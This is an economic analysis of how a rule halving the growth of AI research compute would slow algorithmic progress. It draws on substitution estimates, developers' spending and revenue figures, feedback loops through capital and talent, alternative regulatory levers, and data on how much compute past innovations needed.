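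The model could explain this acceleration if research compute had also started to grow much faster. METR's January figures imply that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a later correction reduced recent values by up to a fifth. Since compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the past, compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year for the model to explain this trend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Computation grew faster than spending because the price per operation fell, but probably not fast enough to match the trend. Better training methods, or AI systems that help with research, may account for some of the difference.

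The acceleration weakens the case for a fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in capability, because the proof of that ratio relies on both having grown at constant rates. It is weaker evidence about the delays themselves, because the slowdown in compute growth that would cause them has not begun. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

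### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

If compute became scarce, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists describe how far this is possible with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research even when the other is plentiful.

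Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites, training compute from Epoch AI, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. Their only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

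Their method assumes that companies keep costs down. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more of it per employee, and they estimate σ from the size of that response. The simpler of their two models has people and raw computing operations as inputs. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes in this model.

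In the other model, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of operations. Small tests can mislead, so researchers need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. The number of experiments a company could run near the frontier is therefore its research compute divided by its training compute. If a laboratory's research compute and the compute needed to train its main model both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

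| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 records | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two models' estimates still differ in every check, though one change to the price data lowers the raw-compute estimate to slightly below 1. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The raw-compute model uses better data. But if it were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

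The frontier-experiments estimate has a deeper problem. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, every company appears to have had the same number of frontier experiments in every year. Training compute also enters both sides of the regression. As a result, whatever the true value of σ, the estimate will be close to zero unless headcount happens to move with relative prices. Using a different constant ratio would not help, since only changes in the ratio over time provide information about σ.

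There is little outside evidence to settle the matter. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, says it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. That is a reason to doubt a value as high as 2.58, but it doesn't measure the value for AI research.

The two models have different implications for a regulator, beyond their different values of σ. If discovery depends on raw compute, any cut in research compute slows it to some extent. If it depends on near-frontier experiments, the effect of a cut depends on what happens to the final training runs. Under this second model, discovery would not slow if the example rule slowed experiments and final runs equally, because near-frontier experiments would be smaller and a laboratory could run as many of them as it would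 have without the rule. If the laboratory instead protected its final runs by cutting experiments, it would run fewer near-frontier experiments, and hiring more researchers would barely compensate.

### How developers divide their research spending

The estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is based on a total of about $5 billion. Epoch AI derived that total from press reports of investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

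Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs from the compute behind each model released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges are wide, and the investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures include a projection for the final months of the year. But even if research compute had cost only the $1 billion listed, final runs would still account for only about 12% of the total.

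The estimate also casts doubt on the ratio Whitfill and Wu use. They treat the $3 billion for training as spending on final training runs and the $1 billion for research as spending on experiments, which implies that experiments used a third as much compute as final runs. If final runs cost only about $500 million, most of what OpenAI calls training must have been experimental, and experiments used about nine times as much compute as final runs.

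How a company divides its budget is also evidence of how much each input contributes. A company that wants the most progress for its money will shift spending until an extra dollar of compute produces as much as an extra dollar of staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.67%.

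In the available figures, compute makes up two-thirds to three-quarters of combined spending on research compute and staff. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Compute's share was therefore 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. The true shares are probably higher, because the staff costs include people who do no research. In an older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

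Anthropic's accounts do not allow the same calculation. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, but the $7.33 billion includes spending on the computers that serve customers.

Spending shares can also mislead when a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants. A Chinese developer short of advanced chips might gain far more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of salaries, so compute would matter more than its share suggests. The shares also apply only to small changes. If compute and researchers are complements, compute matters more as it becomes scarcer.

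Estimates of staff growth vary by company and by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online analysis, finds that the number of employees grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Using headcounts that Epoch AI collected from media reports, it gets 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. These counts don't separate researchers from sales or support staff, so research teams may have grown at a different rate.

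The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but each dollar also bought more computation.

### The direct effect of the example rule

The example rule halves the growth rate of research compute for three years. To estimate its effect, suppose that without the rule compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency would each triple every year. Compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and staff a weight of one-third, and the return to research is 1. These numbers are illustrative but close to the published estimates, except that staff growth is at the top of the range.

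Research effort combines the two inputs as follows:

R = compute^(2/3) × staff^(1/3)

If compute's growth rate halves, compute grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year. If staff still triples, research effort grows by 1.73^(2/3) × 3^(1/3), or about 2.1-fold a year. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate. If staff growth also halves, both inputs and efficiency grow about 1.73-fold a year.

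Over three years, efficiency rises 27-fold without the rule, 9-fold if the rule slows only compute growth, and 5.2-fold if it slows staff growth too. A capability that takes 1,000 units of training compute today would then take 37, 111 or 192 units respectively. The field would end the three years a year behind where it would have been without the rule if only compute growth slowed, and a year and a half behind if both slowed.

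The weight on compute makes a large difference when staff growth continues as before:

| Weight on compute | Weight on staff | Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0× | 27× |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.5× | 15.6× |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.3× | 11.8× |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.1× | 9× |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7× | 5.2× |

In the top row, experiments make no difference to progress, which is close to the exogenous view of compute. The bottom row uses the assumption that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made. If staff growth halves as well, progress is 1.7-fold a year in every row, whatever the weights.

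If staff grew more slowly before the rule, compute would account for more of the progress. If staff only doubles each year and efficiency still triples, the rule cuts efficiency's growth rate by 38% instead of 33%, and efficiency rises 7.7-fold over three years.

A faster starting rate changes the total gains but not the proportional cut in the growth rate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency would otherwise rise tenfold a year, the central estimate for all of training, while compute and staff still triple. The return to research is then about 2.1. Slower compute growth reduces progress to 4.6-fold a year, and the three-year gain falls from 1,000-fold to 100-fold. The growth rate is still a third lower and the field is still a year behind, but a year brings much more progress at this faster rate.

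The fixed weights in these calculations correspond to a σ of 1. If σ were instead 2.58, the value from the raw-compute model, the three-year gain with unchanged staff growth would be about 11-fold, because the extra researchers could replace more of the missing compute. If raw compute and staff were perfect complements, the gain would be 5.2-fold. These two assumptions about substitution are very far apart, but the three-year gains differ only by a factor of about two.

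These figures all assume that progress adjusts immediately to slower growth in inputs. In the Jones equation it adjusts gradually, because research effort on the first day of the rule is the same as on the day before. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes a matter of months, and somewhat longer during a slowdown. That delay still matters for a three-year rule. With λ and β both equal to 1, efficiency would rise about 13-fold by the end of the rule, rather than 9-fold, if only compute growth slowed, and about 9-fold, rather than 5.2-fold, if staff growth slowed too.

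The rest of the loss would come after the rule ended. Research compute would grow at its old rate again, but from a lower level than without the rule. If only compute had slowed, algorithmic efficiency would gradually settle at a third of what it would have been without the rule, the same one-year delay as before. Measuring progress on the day the rule expired would therefore underestimate the rule's effect.

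The rule would also make training runs smaller. If growth in compute for final training runs slowed in line with research compute, and efficiency rose 9-fold, effective compute would rise 47-fold over the three years, compared with 729-fold without the rule. If staff growth slowed too, effective compute would rise 27-fold. In both cases, the smaller training runs reduce effective compute by a factor of 5.2, at least as much as the slower improvement in methods does.

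The rule could slow staff growth without mentioning it, because the same investors pay for chips and salaries. A company short of compute might instead use the money it saved to hire more researchers. Its decision would depend partly on whether slower progress reduced its revenue and its ability to raise capital.

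## Trace the loop from better models to revenue, capital and talent

If a rule slows progress, it may also reduce the money that pays for progress. Better models bring in revenue and raise investors' expectations of more. Both bring in capital, which companies spend on computing power and salaries. These attract researchers, who develop better methods and so better models. Because of this feedback loop, a restriction on one input could depress the others and make the total slowdown larger than the rule's direct effect.

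The Jones equation describes the last link, from research inputs to better methods. Evidence for the other links comes mainly from company accounts and varies a lot in quality.

### From better models to revenue

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the revenue and operating losses in this table. The compute costs come from Reuters and Hindustan Times, which took them from the same filing.

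| Anthropic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | – | – | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | – | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion | $693 million |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | – | 11% | 36% | 96% |

Anthropic's revenue rose about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, probably in large part because its models improved. Anthropic trained its models for coding early, which attracted business customers. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. If a better model can do more of a customer's work, the customer uses it more and pays more.

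Model capability doesn't fully explain revenue growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI developers' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic's rivals were also improving their models, so some of the difference in growth must come from products, prices, the computing power available to serve customers, or customers won from competitors.

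A company that wins customers from a competitor increases its own revenue but not the industry's. If a rule slowed every company equally, their relative positions would change little, and industry revenue might fall much less than the revenue of a single company that fell behind its rivals. Anthropic is partly worried about its relative position. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

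There is less evidence that better models increase output across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Some customers may therefore be paying for results they expect later, and might spend less if a rule made future models look less promising. A company that already relies on a model to write software has less reason to cut back.

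### From revenue and expectations to capital

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion covered about 38% of its $34 billion in costs. These figures come from leaked accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, treats them as reported figures, not filed ones. Anthropic's revenue covered a similar share of its costs that year. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that most of the money AI developers spend comes from investors, based on their expectations, rather than from current revenue.

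Anthropic's latest results are an exception. Its revenue almost covered its operating costs in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but the company did not spend most of that money. Most of the loss reflects a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares.

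Anthropic can meet its spending commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Daily Sabah reports that the company has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $50 billion a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

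Because so much of the money comes from investors who expect profits years later, a rule could have an effect before it starts. If a government announces a rule that will take effect in two years, investors can lower their valuation of a company the same day, before the rule has stopped any experiment. For example, a company worth $2 trillion that wants to raise $50 billion by selling new shares has to sell shares worth about 2.5% of its value. If its valuation falls to $1.5 trillion, it has to sell about 3.3%.

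Valuations can change within a week. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some unnamed current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The drop followed an event where Anthropic disclosed financial details, and it came during a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares. Investors were reacting to financial news, so the drop doesn't show how they would respond to regulation. Companies continued to seek very large sums despite the fall in shares. Meta was planning to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

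Announcing the rule could even speed up research for a while, if companies hurried to buy chips and run experiments before it took effect. Investors might also expect higher profits if companies could spend less on research to keep up with each other. The example rule still lets research compute grow, so it would probably alarm investors less than a complete pause.

Some suppliers of computing power also invest in their customers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which plans to spend about $114.5 billion with Google. If a rule reduced what Anthropic buys, its suppliers would lose sales and might have less reason to invest. But a supplier might instead support a struggling customer to protect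 a contract worth much more than the investment.

### From capital to computing power and researchers

Company accounts are good evidence that developers turn capital into computing power, which was Anthropic's largest expense in 2025. But more money does not always buy proportionally more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

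Higher prices also absorb some of the money. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI has pushed up prices over the past two years and that memory chips have become much more expensive. If investment fell, some of these prices would probably fall too. Each dollar would then buy more, so computing power would fall by less than spending.

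The link from capital to talent has the weakest evidence. Developers' staff grew with their funding, but without separate figures for researchers, outsiders can't tell how many researchers would leave the field if funding fell. Pay, access to compute, visas and a company's mission could all affect their decisions.

Changes in pay may take years to affect the number of researchers. Researchers take years to train, so when companies compete for the few experienced ones, much of the extra money goes into higher salaries. If budgets fell, salaries might fall first, and most researchers would stay as long as other industries offered them less. A rule lasting three years might therefore reduce pay much more than it reduced research. A longer one could also discourage students from entering the field. Companies that pay staff partly in shares could lose people sooner, because a lower valuation immediately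 reduces the value of that pay.

A researcher who wants to test ideas on thousands of chips has few possible employers. If a rule restricts one company, its researchers have a reason to join a competitor with more compute. If it restricts every company, they gain nothing by moving, but some may find the work less interesting and leave the field. Visas mainly affect which country a researcher works in. Higher revenue does not make them easier to get, so they can limit hiring even when a company has plenty of money.

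Anthropic's history offers some evidence about how a company's mission affects where researchers work. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and its legal form obliges it to balance profit with the benefit of humanity. Their move shows that researchers will leave a leading developer, but the founders kept building advanced AI, so the field did not lose them. Researchers who care about a company's mission might also accept lower pay, which would weaken the link between capital and talent. One case can't show how often mission influences researchers' choices.

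### Why strengths multiply along a loop and add across loops

The strength of a loop is the share of an initial change that returns after one pass. Suppose 1% better models increase a company's budget by 0.5%, a 1% larger budget buys 0.8% more research inputs, and 1% more inputs lead to 1% better models. One pass then returns 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.4, of the original improvement. The strengths multiply because each link acts on the output of the one before, so a single weak link limits the whole loop. If the budget rose by only 0.1%, one pass would return 0.08 of the improvement.

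The effects of separate loops add up because each loop improves the models. If better models also led to more useful training data, and this returned another 0.2 of the original improvement, the total returned would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Adding the effects this way is accurate when the changes are small.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, and higher output creates an economic one by paying for more research. Growth accelerates if the combined effect of the two loops outweighs diminishing returns. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account in World Commerce Review, this requires that each dollar spent on running AI models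 eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI development. In their model, output can mean a country's gross domestic product (GDP) or one company's revenue. A single growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this company-level loop is already operating. The rise in memory prices suggests that the industry as a whole cannot expand so easily.

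The economic loop in their model has two routes back to better models. Along one, revenue pays for training compute and data, which improve models directly without any new algorithm. Along the other, revenue pays for experimental compute and for running AI systems that assist research. These improve algorithms, which then improve models. Diminishing returns weaken this longer route. In symbols:

economic loop strength = m × (t + d) + a × m × (e + k) / β

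Here m is the percentage rise in output from 1% better models. The letters t, d and a stand for the improvement in models from 1% more training compute, 1% more data and 1% higher algorithmic efficiency. The letters e and k stand for the increase in algorithmic improvements from 1% more experimental compute and 1% more compute for AI research assistants. As in the Jones equation, β measures diminishing returns. The formula assumes that investment in compute and data rises one-for-one with output. The full model adds a loop for AI systems that speed up research whether or not they bring in revenue.

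Several things accumulate in this model, including algorithms, compute and data, and each can affect the growth of the others. Davidson and colleagues record these effects in a matrix, a table with one entry for every pair. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the effects, and growth accelerates if it exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues derive their sum from this condition.

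The model takes the number of human researchers as given, so its formula leaves out the step from capital to talent, which is central to the argument about regulation. Adding that step would create another route, whose strength would depend on how many more researchers a larger budget attracts. The route would add little if extra money mainly raised salaries.

Both groups of economists studied when AI progress would speed up, and neither modelled a restriction. Using their results to predict the effect of regulation assumes that each link in the loop works equally well in reverse. Long contracts are one reason to doubt this, since a company can sign one much faster than it can get out of it.

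### How the loop would amplify the example rule

Call the total loop strength s. An initial cut in the growth of inputs returns as a further cut s times as large. That returns as another cut of s², and so on. The total effect, relative to the initial cut, is:

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

At a loop strength of 0.3, the total reduction is about 1.4 times the initial cut, and at 0.6 it is 2.5 times. At 1 or above, the effects keep adding up without limit, so the formula no longer applies.

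If staff growth stays the same, the example rule directly cuts the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by a third, from threefold to about 2.1-fold a year. The next table applies the formula to that cut, using illustrative loop strengths and assuming that the full effect arrives immediately.

| Loop strength | Total effect relative to the initial cut | Cut in growth rate | Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over three years |
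|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 33% | 2.1× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 48% | 1.8× | 5.6× |
| 0.6 | 2.5× | 83% | 1.2× | 1.7× |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with how the rule works. The rule caps research compute at less than the companies it restricts would like to use. Losing some revenue would not reduce their research compute as long as they could still afford the permitted amount, so the loop could slow only the other inputs, mainly staff.

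If companies bought all the compute the rule allowed, staff would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold to produce the middle row. If staff stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would fall by two-thirds, twice the initial cut. The effect could reach 2.5 times the initial cut only if companies bought less compute than the rule allowed or began to lose researchers, in which case lack of money would restrict them more than the law did.

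The loop also takes time. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one in which AI directly assists research. If each pass took a year, a loop strength of 0.6 would raise the effect to 1.6 times the initial cut after one pass and about 2 times after two, so part of the effect might arrive after the three-year rule had ended. Changes in investors' expectations could shorten the delay.

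### Why the loop strength is unknown

Revenue has grown about threefold a year at a typical developer, and METR's time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year if it doubled every seven months. On those trends, a 1% longer time horizon goes with about 0.92% more revenue, though this may not show how strongly better models raise revenue.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.454%. If the whole budget grows in line with revenue and the return to research is 1, then 1% more revenue eventually adds 1% to training compute and 1% to algorithmic efficiency, or about 2% to effective compute. Multiplying 0.92 by 0.454 and 2 gives a loop strength of 0.84. At that strength, the total effect of a restriction would be about six times its initial effect.

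This result comes mostly from the assumptions. The calculation assumes that better models cause all revenue growth and that revenue causes all growth in inputs. When revenue, compute and algorithms grow at similar rates, those assumptions always produce a number close to 1. The loop's strength would be about 0.3 if better models caused only about a third of revenue growth, and about 0.6 if they caused about 70%. The rest of the growth might come from better products, larger sales teams or customers who were slow to adopt earlier models.

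A better estimate would need cases where models improved or fell behind for reasons unrelated to money, and the developer's budget then changed. Cunningham and colleagues want credible estimates of how developers' financing costs respond to changes in capability. Their economic model needs five elasticities that the simpler version does not, and they leave its calibration to future work.

One number may not suit every company or year, either. In 2025, OpenAI needed outside money for most of its costs, so a loss of investor confidence could have affected it quickly. Anthropic nearly covered its operating costs from revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could have kept its existing research going for longer without new investment.

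### Cash, contracts, governments and other buyers

Companies with large reserves could keep spending after their revenue slowed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That would cover about seven years of compute at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. It would cover about two years of Anthropic's future commitments, which average $50 billion to $80 billion a year, without any revenue. Reserves could therefore delay the feedback from revenue to spending for much of the example rule's three years, but perhaps not for a longer rule.

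Contracts also keep spending up. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic cannot cancel many parts of its agreements, or must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. If its revenue fell, it would still have to pay for most of that computing power and would have to cut other spending, which might mean deeper cuts to salaries, even though the formal model of the loop does not include researchers.

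A government could replace private investors. Budgets would then depend on political decisions, and lower revenue would no longer reduce them. The government that imposed the rule would have little reason to do this, but a foreign government might fund developers that the rule did not cover. Matching the average annual commitments of Anthropic alone would cost at least $50 billion a year.

The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the industry is already short of compute, so a restriction might not push demand below supply. If the rule covered only some developers, others could buy the chips those developers can't use and continue the research.

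If the example rule covered every developer, they could use the freed chips to serve customers, because the rule limits only research compute. At Anthropic's spending levels in the first half of 2026, moving a tenth of research compute to customers would increase the compute available to them by about a quarter. If customers wanted more than the company could supply, its revenue would rise. The rule could therefore raise revenue at first and might later lower it, as models improved more slowly than customers had expected.

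A tax on the use of AI models would not have this offsetting effect, because it would reduce revenue without freeing compute for customers. felipecalerof expects such a tax to slow progress indirectly through the same loop. He also argues that a restriction lasting about five years could make chips improve more slowly, because manufacturers learn by producing them and benefit from large volumes. The loop would then include chip manufacturers as well as AI companies, but a three-year rule might end before the effect became large.

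### When restricting compute raises spending on researchers

A limit on compute also frees money that a developer could spend on researchers. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff. Without the limit, both would triple in a year, to $6 billion and $3 billion. With the limit, and no change in prices, spending on research compute could rise only to about $3.5 billion. If the total budget still reached $9 billion, the developer would have about $5.5 billion for staff, 85% more than without the limit.

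Staff spending would fall below $3 billion only if the total budget were more than 28% smaller than it would have been without the rule. That threshold rises to about 54% by the end of the third year, as the gap between permitted and planned compute widens. A strict limit on compute is therefore less likely to reduce spending on researchers than the simple loop suggests, unless investors withdraw a lot of money or extra researchers are of little use.

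How useful extra researchers are when compute is limited depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. A limit on compute affects a company much like a rise in the price of compute, since the company would pay more than the market price for more. In the standard theory of how firms choose inputs, the company hires more researchers if σ is greater than the percentage by which it reduces its research when research becomes 1% more expensive. If σ is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, hiring would fall only if companies cut their research by more than 2.58% for each 1% rise in its cost. If σ is close to zero, as in their model of frontier experiments, almost any reduction in research would also reduce hiring.

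| | Research budgets hold up | Research budgets fall sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can replace experiments | Companies spend more on researchers | Spending on researchers may rise or fall |
| Researchers need experiments | Companies move money to customers, data or reserves | Companies cut both compute and researchers |

Restrictions are most likely to reduce every input when researchers need compute to be productive and companies depend on investors who expect rapid progress. But companies with large cash reserves and revenue from existing products could keep hiring, at least for a few years.

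In the example, spending all the freed money on hiring would increase research effort 2.55-fold in the first year. The increase would be 2.1-fold if staff only tripled, and threefold without the rule. The 2.55-fold figure assumes the company can find 5.5 times as many researchers at the same pay. If every developer tried to hire from the same small group, most of the extra money would go into higher salaries, and research would increase much less.

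## Choose what the rule restricts

A company that can't buy more chips can spend the money on staff, and one that can't enlarge its final training run can use the spare compute for experiments. The effect of a rule therefore depends heavily on what it limits. A regulator could restrict training runs, research compute, data centres, sales, staff or the research itself.

### What each lever reaches

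A cap on training runs limits the number of operations in any single run. It immediately restricts the capability that comes from scale and reduces the benefit of scale-dependent methods. But final runs seem to take only about a tenth of a leading developer's research compute, so the developer could continue most of its experiments. The cap would still slow some discoveries. felipecalerof argues that reasoning models would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, however much compute a laboratory had used to look for them.

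To enforce the cap, inspectors have to confirm that a data centre isn't hiding a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The slowed connections could still carry the text a model writes for customers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. Most mechanisms of this kind need years of development.

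A cap or tax on research compute covers experiments as well as final runs, so it has the most direct effect on the search for new methods. A cap gives the regulator more certainty about how much compute companies will use, while a tax gives it more certainty about what the rule will cost them. A tax also lets companies keep the experiments they value most. As models become more profitable, however, companies will pay more for the same compute, so a fixed tax rate will restrain them less.

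A data-centre moratorium limits all computing power, including what serves customers and what runs specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold. Its effect on research is hard to predict, because companies could install newer chips in existing buildings and would still decide how to divide the computers they already have. If Anthropic moved a third of the compute that serves its customers to research, for example, its research compute would rise by up to about 12%, but it would lose some revenue.

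Deployment taxes affect research mainly through revenue. felipecalerof proposes a tax that rises with a model's capability, but he intends it to slow job losses, and he warns that customers could avoid a high rate by running freely downloadable models themselves. The effect of licensing depends on whether developers need a licence to train a model or to release it. A release licence would delay revenue but not restrict experiments, while a training licence could work much like a training cap if its conditions were strict enough. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants developers to make safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A neutral third party would have to certify the safety case before the developer could proceed.

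A limit on hiring restricts research staff, the other main input. With the weights used earlier for the example rule, halving staff growth for three years would cut the efficiency gain from 27-fold to about 16-fold, compared with 9-fold if compute growth halved. A hiring limit also requires a legal definition of a researcher, which companies could evade with contractors or new job titles. Immigration limits have a less certain effect, because a researcher who can't get a visa may do the same work in another country.

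### How much compute past innovations needed

A limit on research compute slows discovery only if researchers need a lot of compute to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models at release, and their developers had described the training in detail.

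For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also calculated the combined speed of the chips from their number and type. Training the models in the transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Where a paper left out details, he sometimes got figures from its authors.

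Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed many chips at once. Work on one method of dividing a model between chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have stayed within a compute cap. A limit of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

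The result for eight H100s is probably too generous, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the other 13 used more than 10²² operations. The one that used the most was a version of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several pieces of text ahead. Eight H100s running at half their top speed would take about three years to repeat its experiments. A hardware cap would not forbid that work, but few researchers would wait so long.

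Published experiments also leave out failures. If ten ideas failed for every one that worked, and each took a similar amount of compute to test, each success would have required eleven times the published amount. But researchers short of compute could run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything companies kept secret, and the largest developers may have made their most compute-intensive discoveries in private.

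Innovations are becoming more expensive. For those that needed significant compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar could buy rose only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level might slow progress. Part of the rise in operations may come from researchers using the extra chips they have.

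Under the example rule, a leading developer would still have enough compute to develop any of these innovations. Even the one that needed the most compute used only about a four-hundredth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run. But the rule would limit how many ideas a developer could test. If the compute needed for an innovation keeps rising 2.5-fold a year and permitted research compute rises 1.7-fold a year, then after three years a developer could make about a third as many attempts of this kind as today. Without the rule, it could make about two-thirds more than today.

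### Cheap discoveries with large payoffs

Barnett's finding seems to conflict with the MIT study, in which most of the measured gain depended on large training runs. But Barnett counted all innovations equally, regardless of their benefits, so the transformer counts the same as an innovation that saves a little memory. The MIT researchers attributed most of the gain to two innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing.

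These two innovations took very different amounts of compute to discover. Eight H100s at half speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in under three hours. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as many operations and would take the same chips ten months. The most valuable innovation was among those that needed the least compute, so a cap on experiments looks even less effective when innovations are weighted by their benefits.

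The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a tight cap on that size could have removed most of its benefit without preventing its invention. The two studies are compatible because Barnett measured the compute used in a method's first experiments, while the MIT researchers estimated how much compute the method saved in a finished model.

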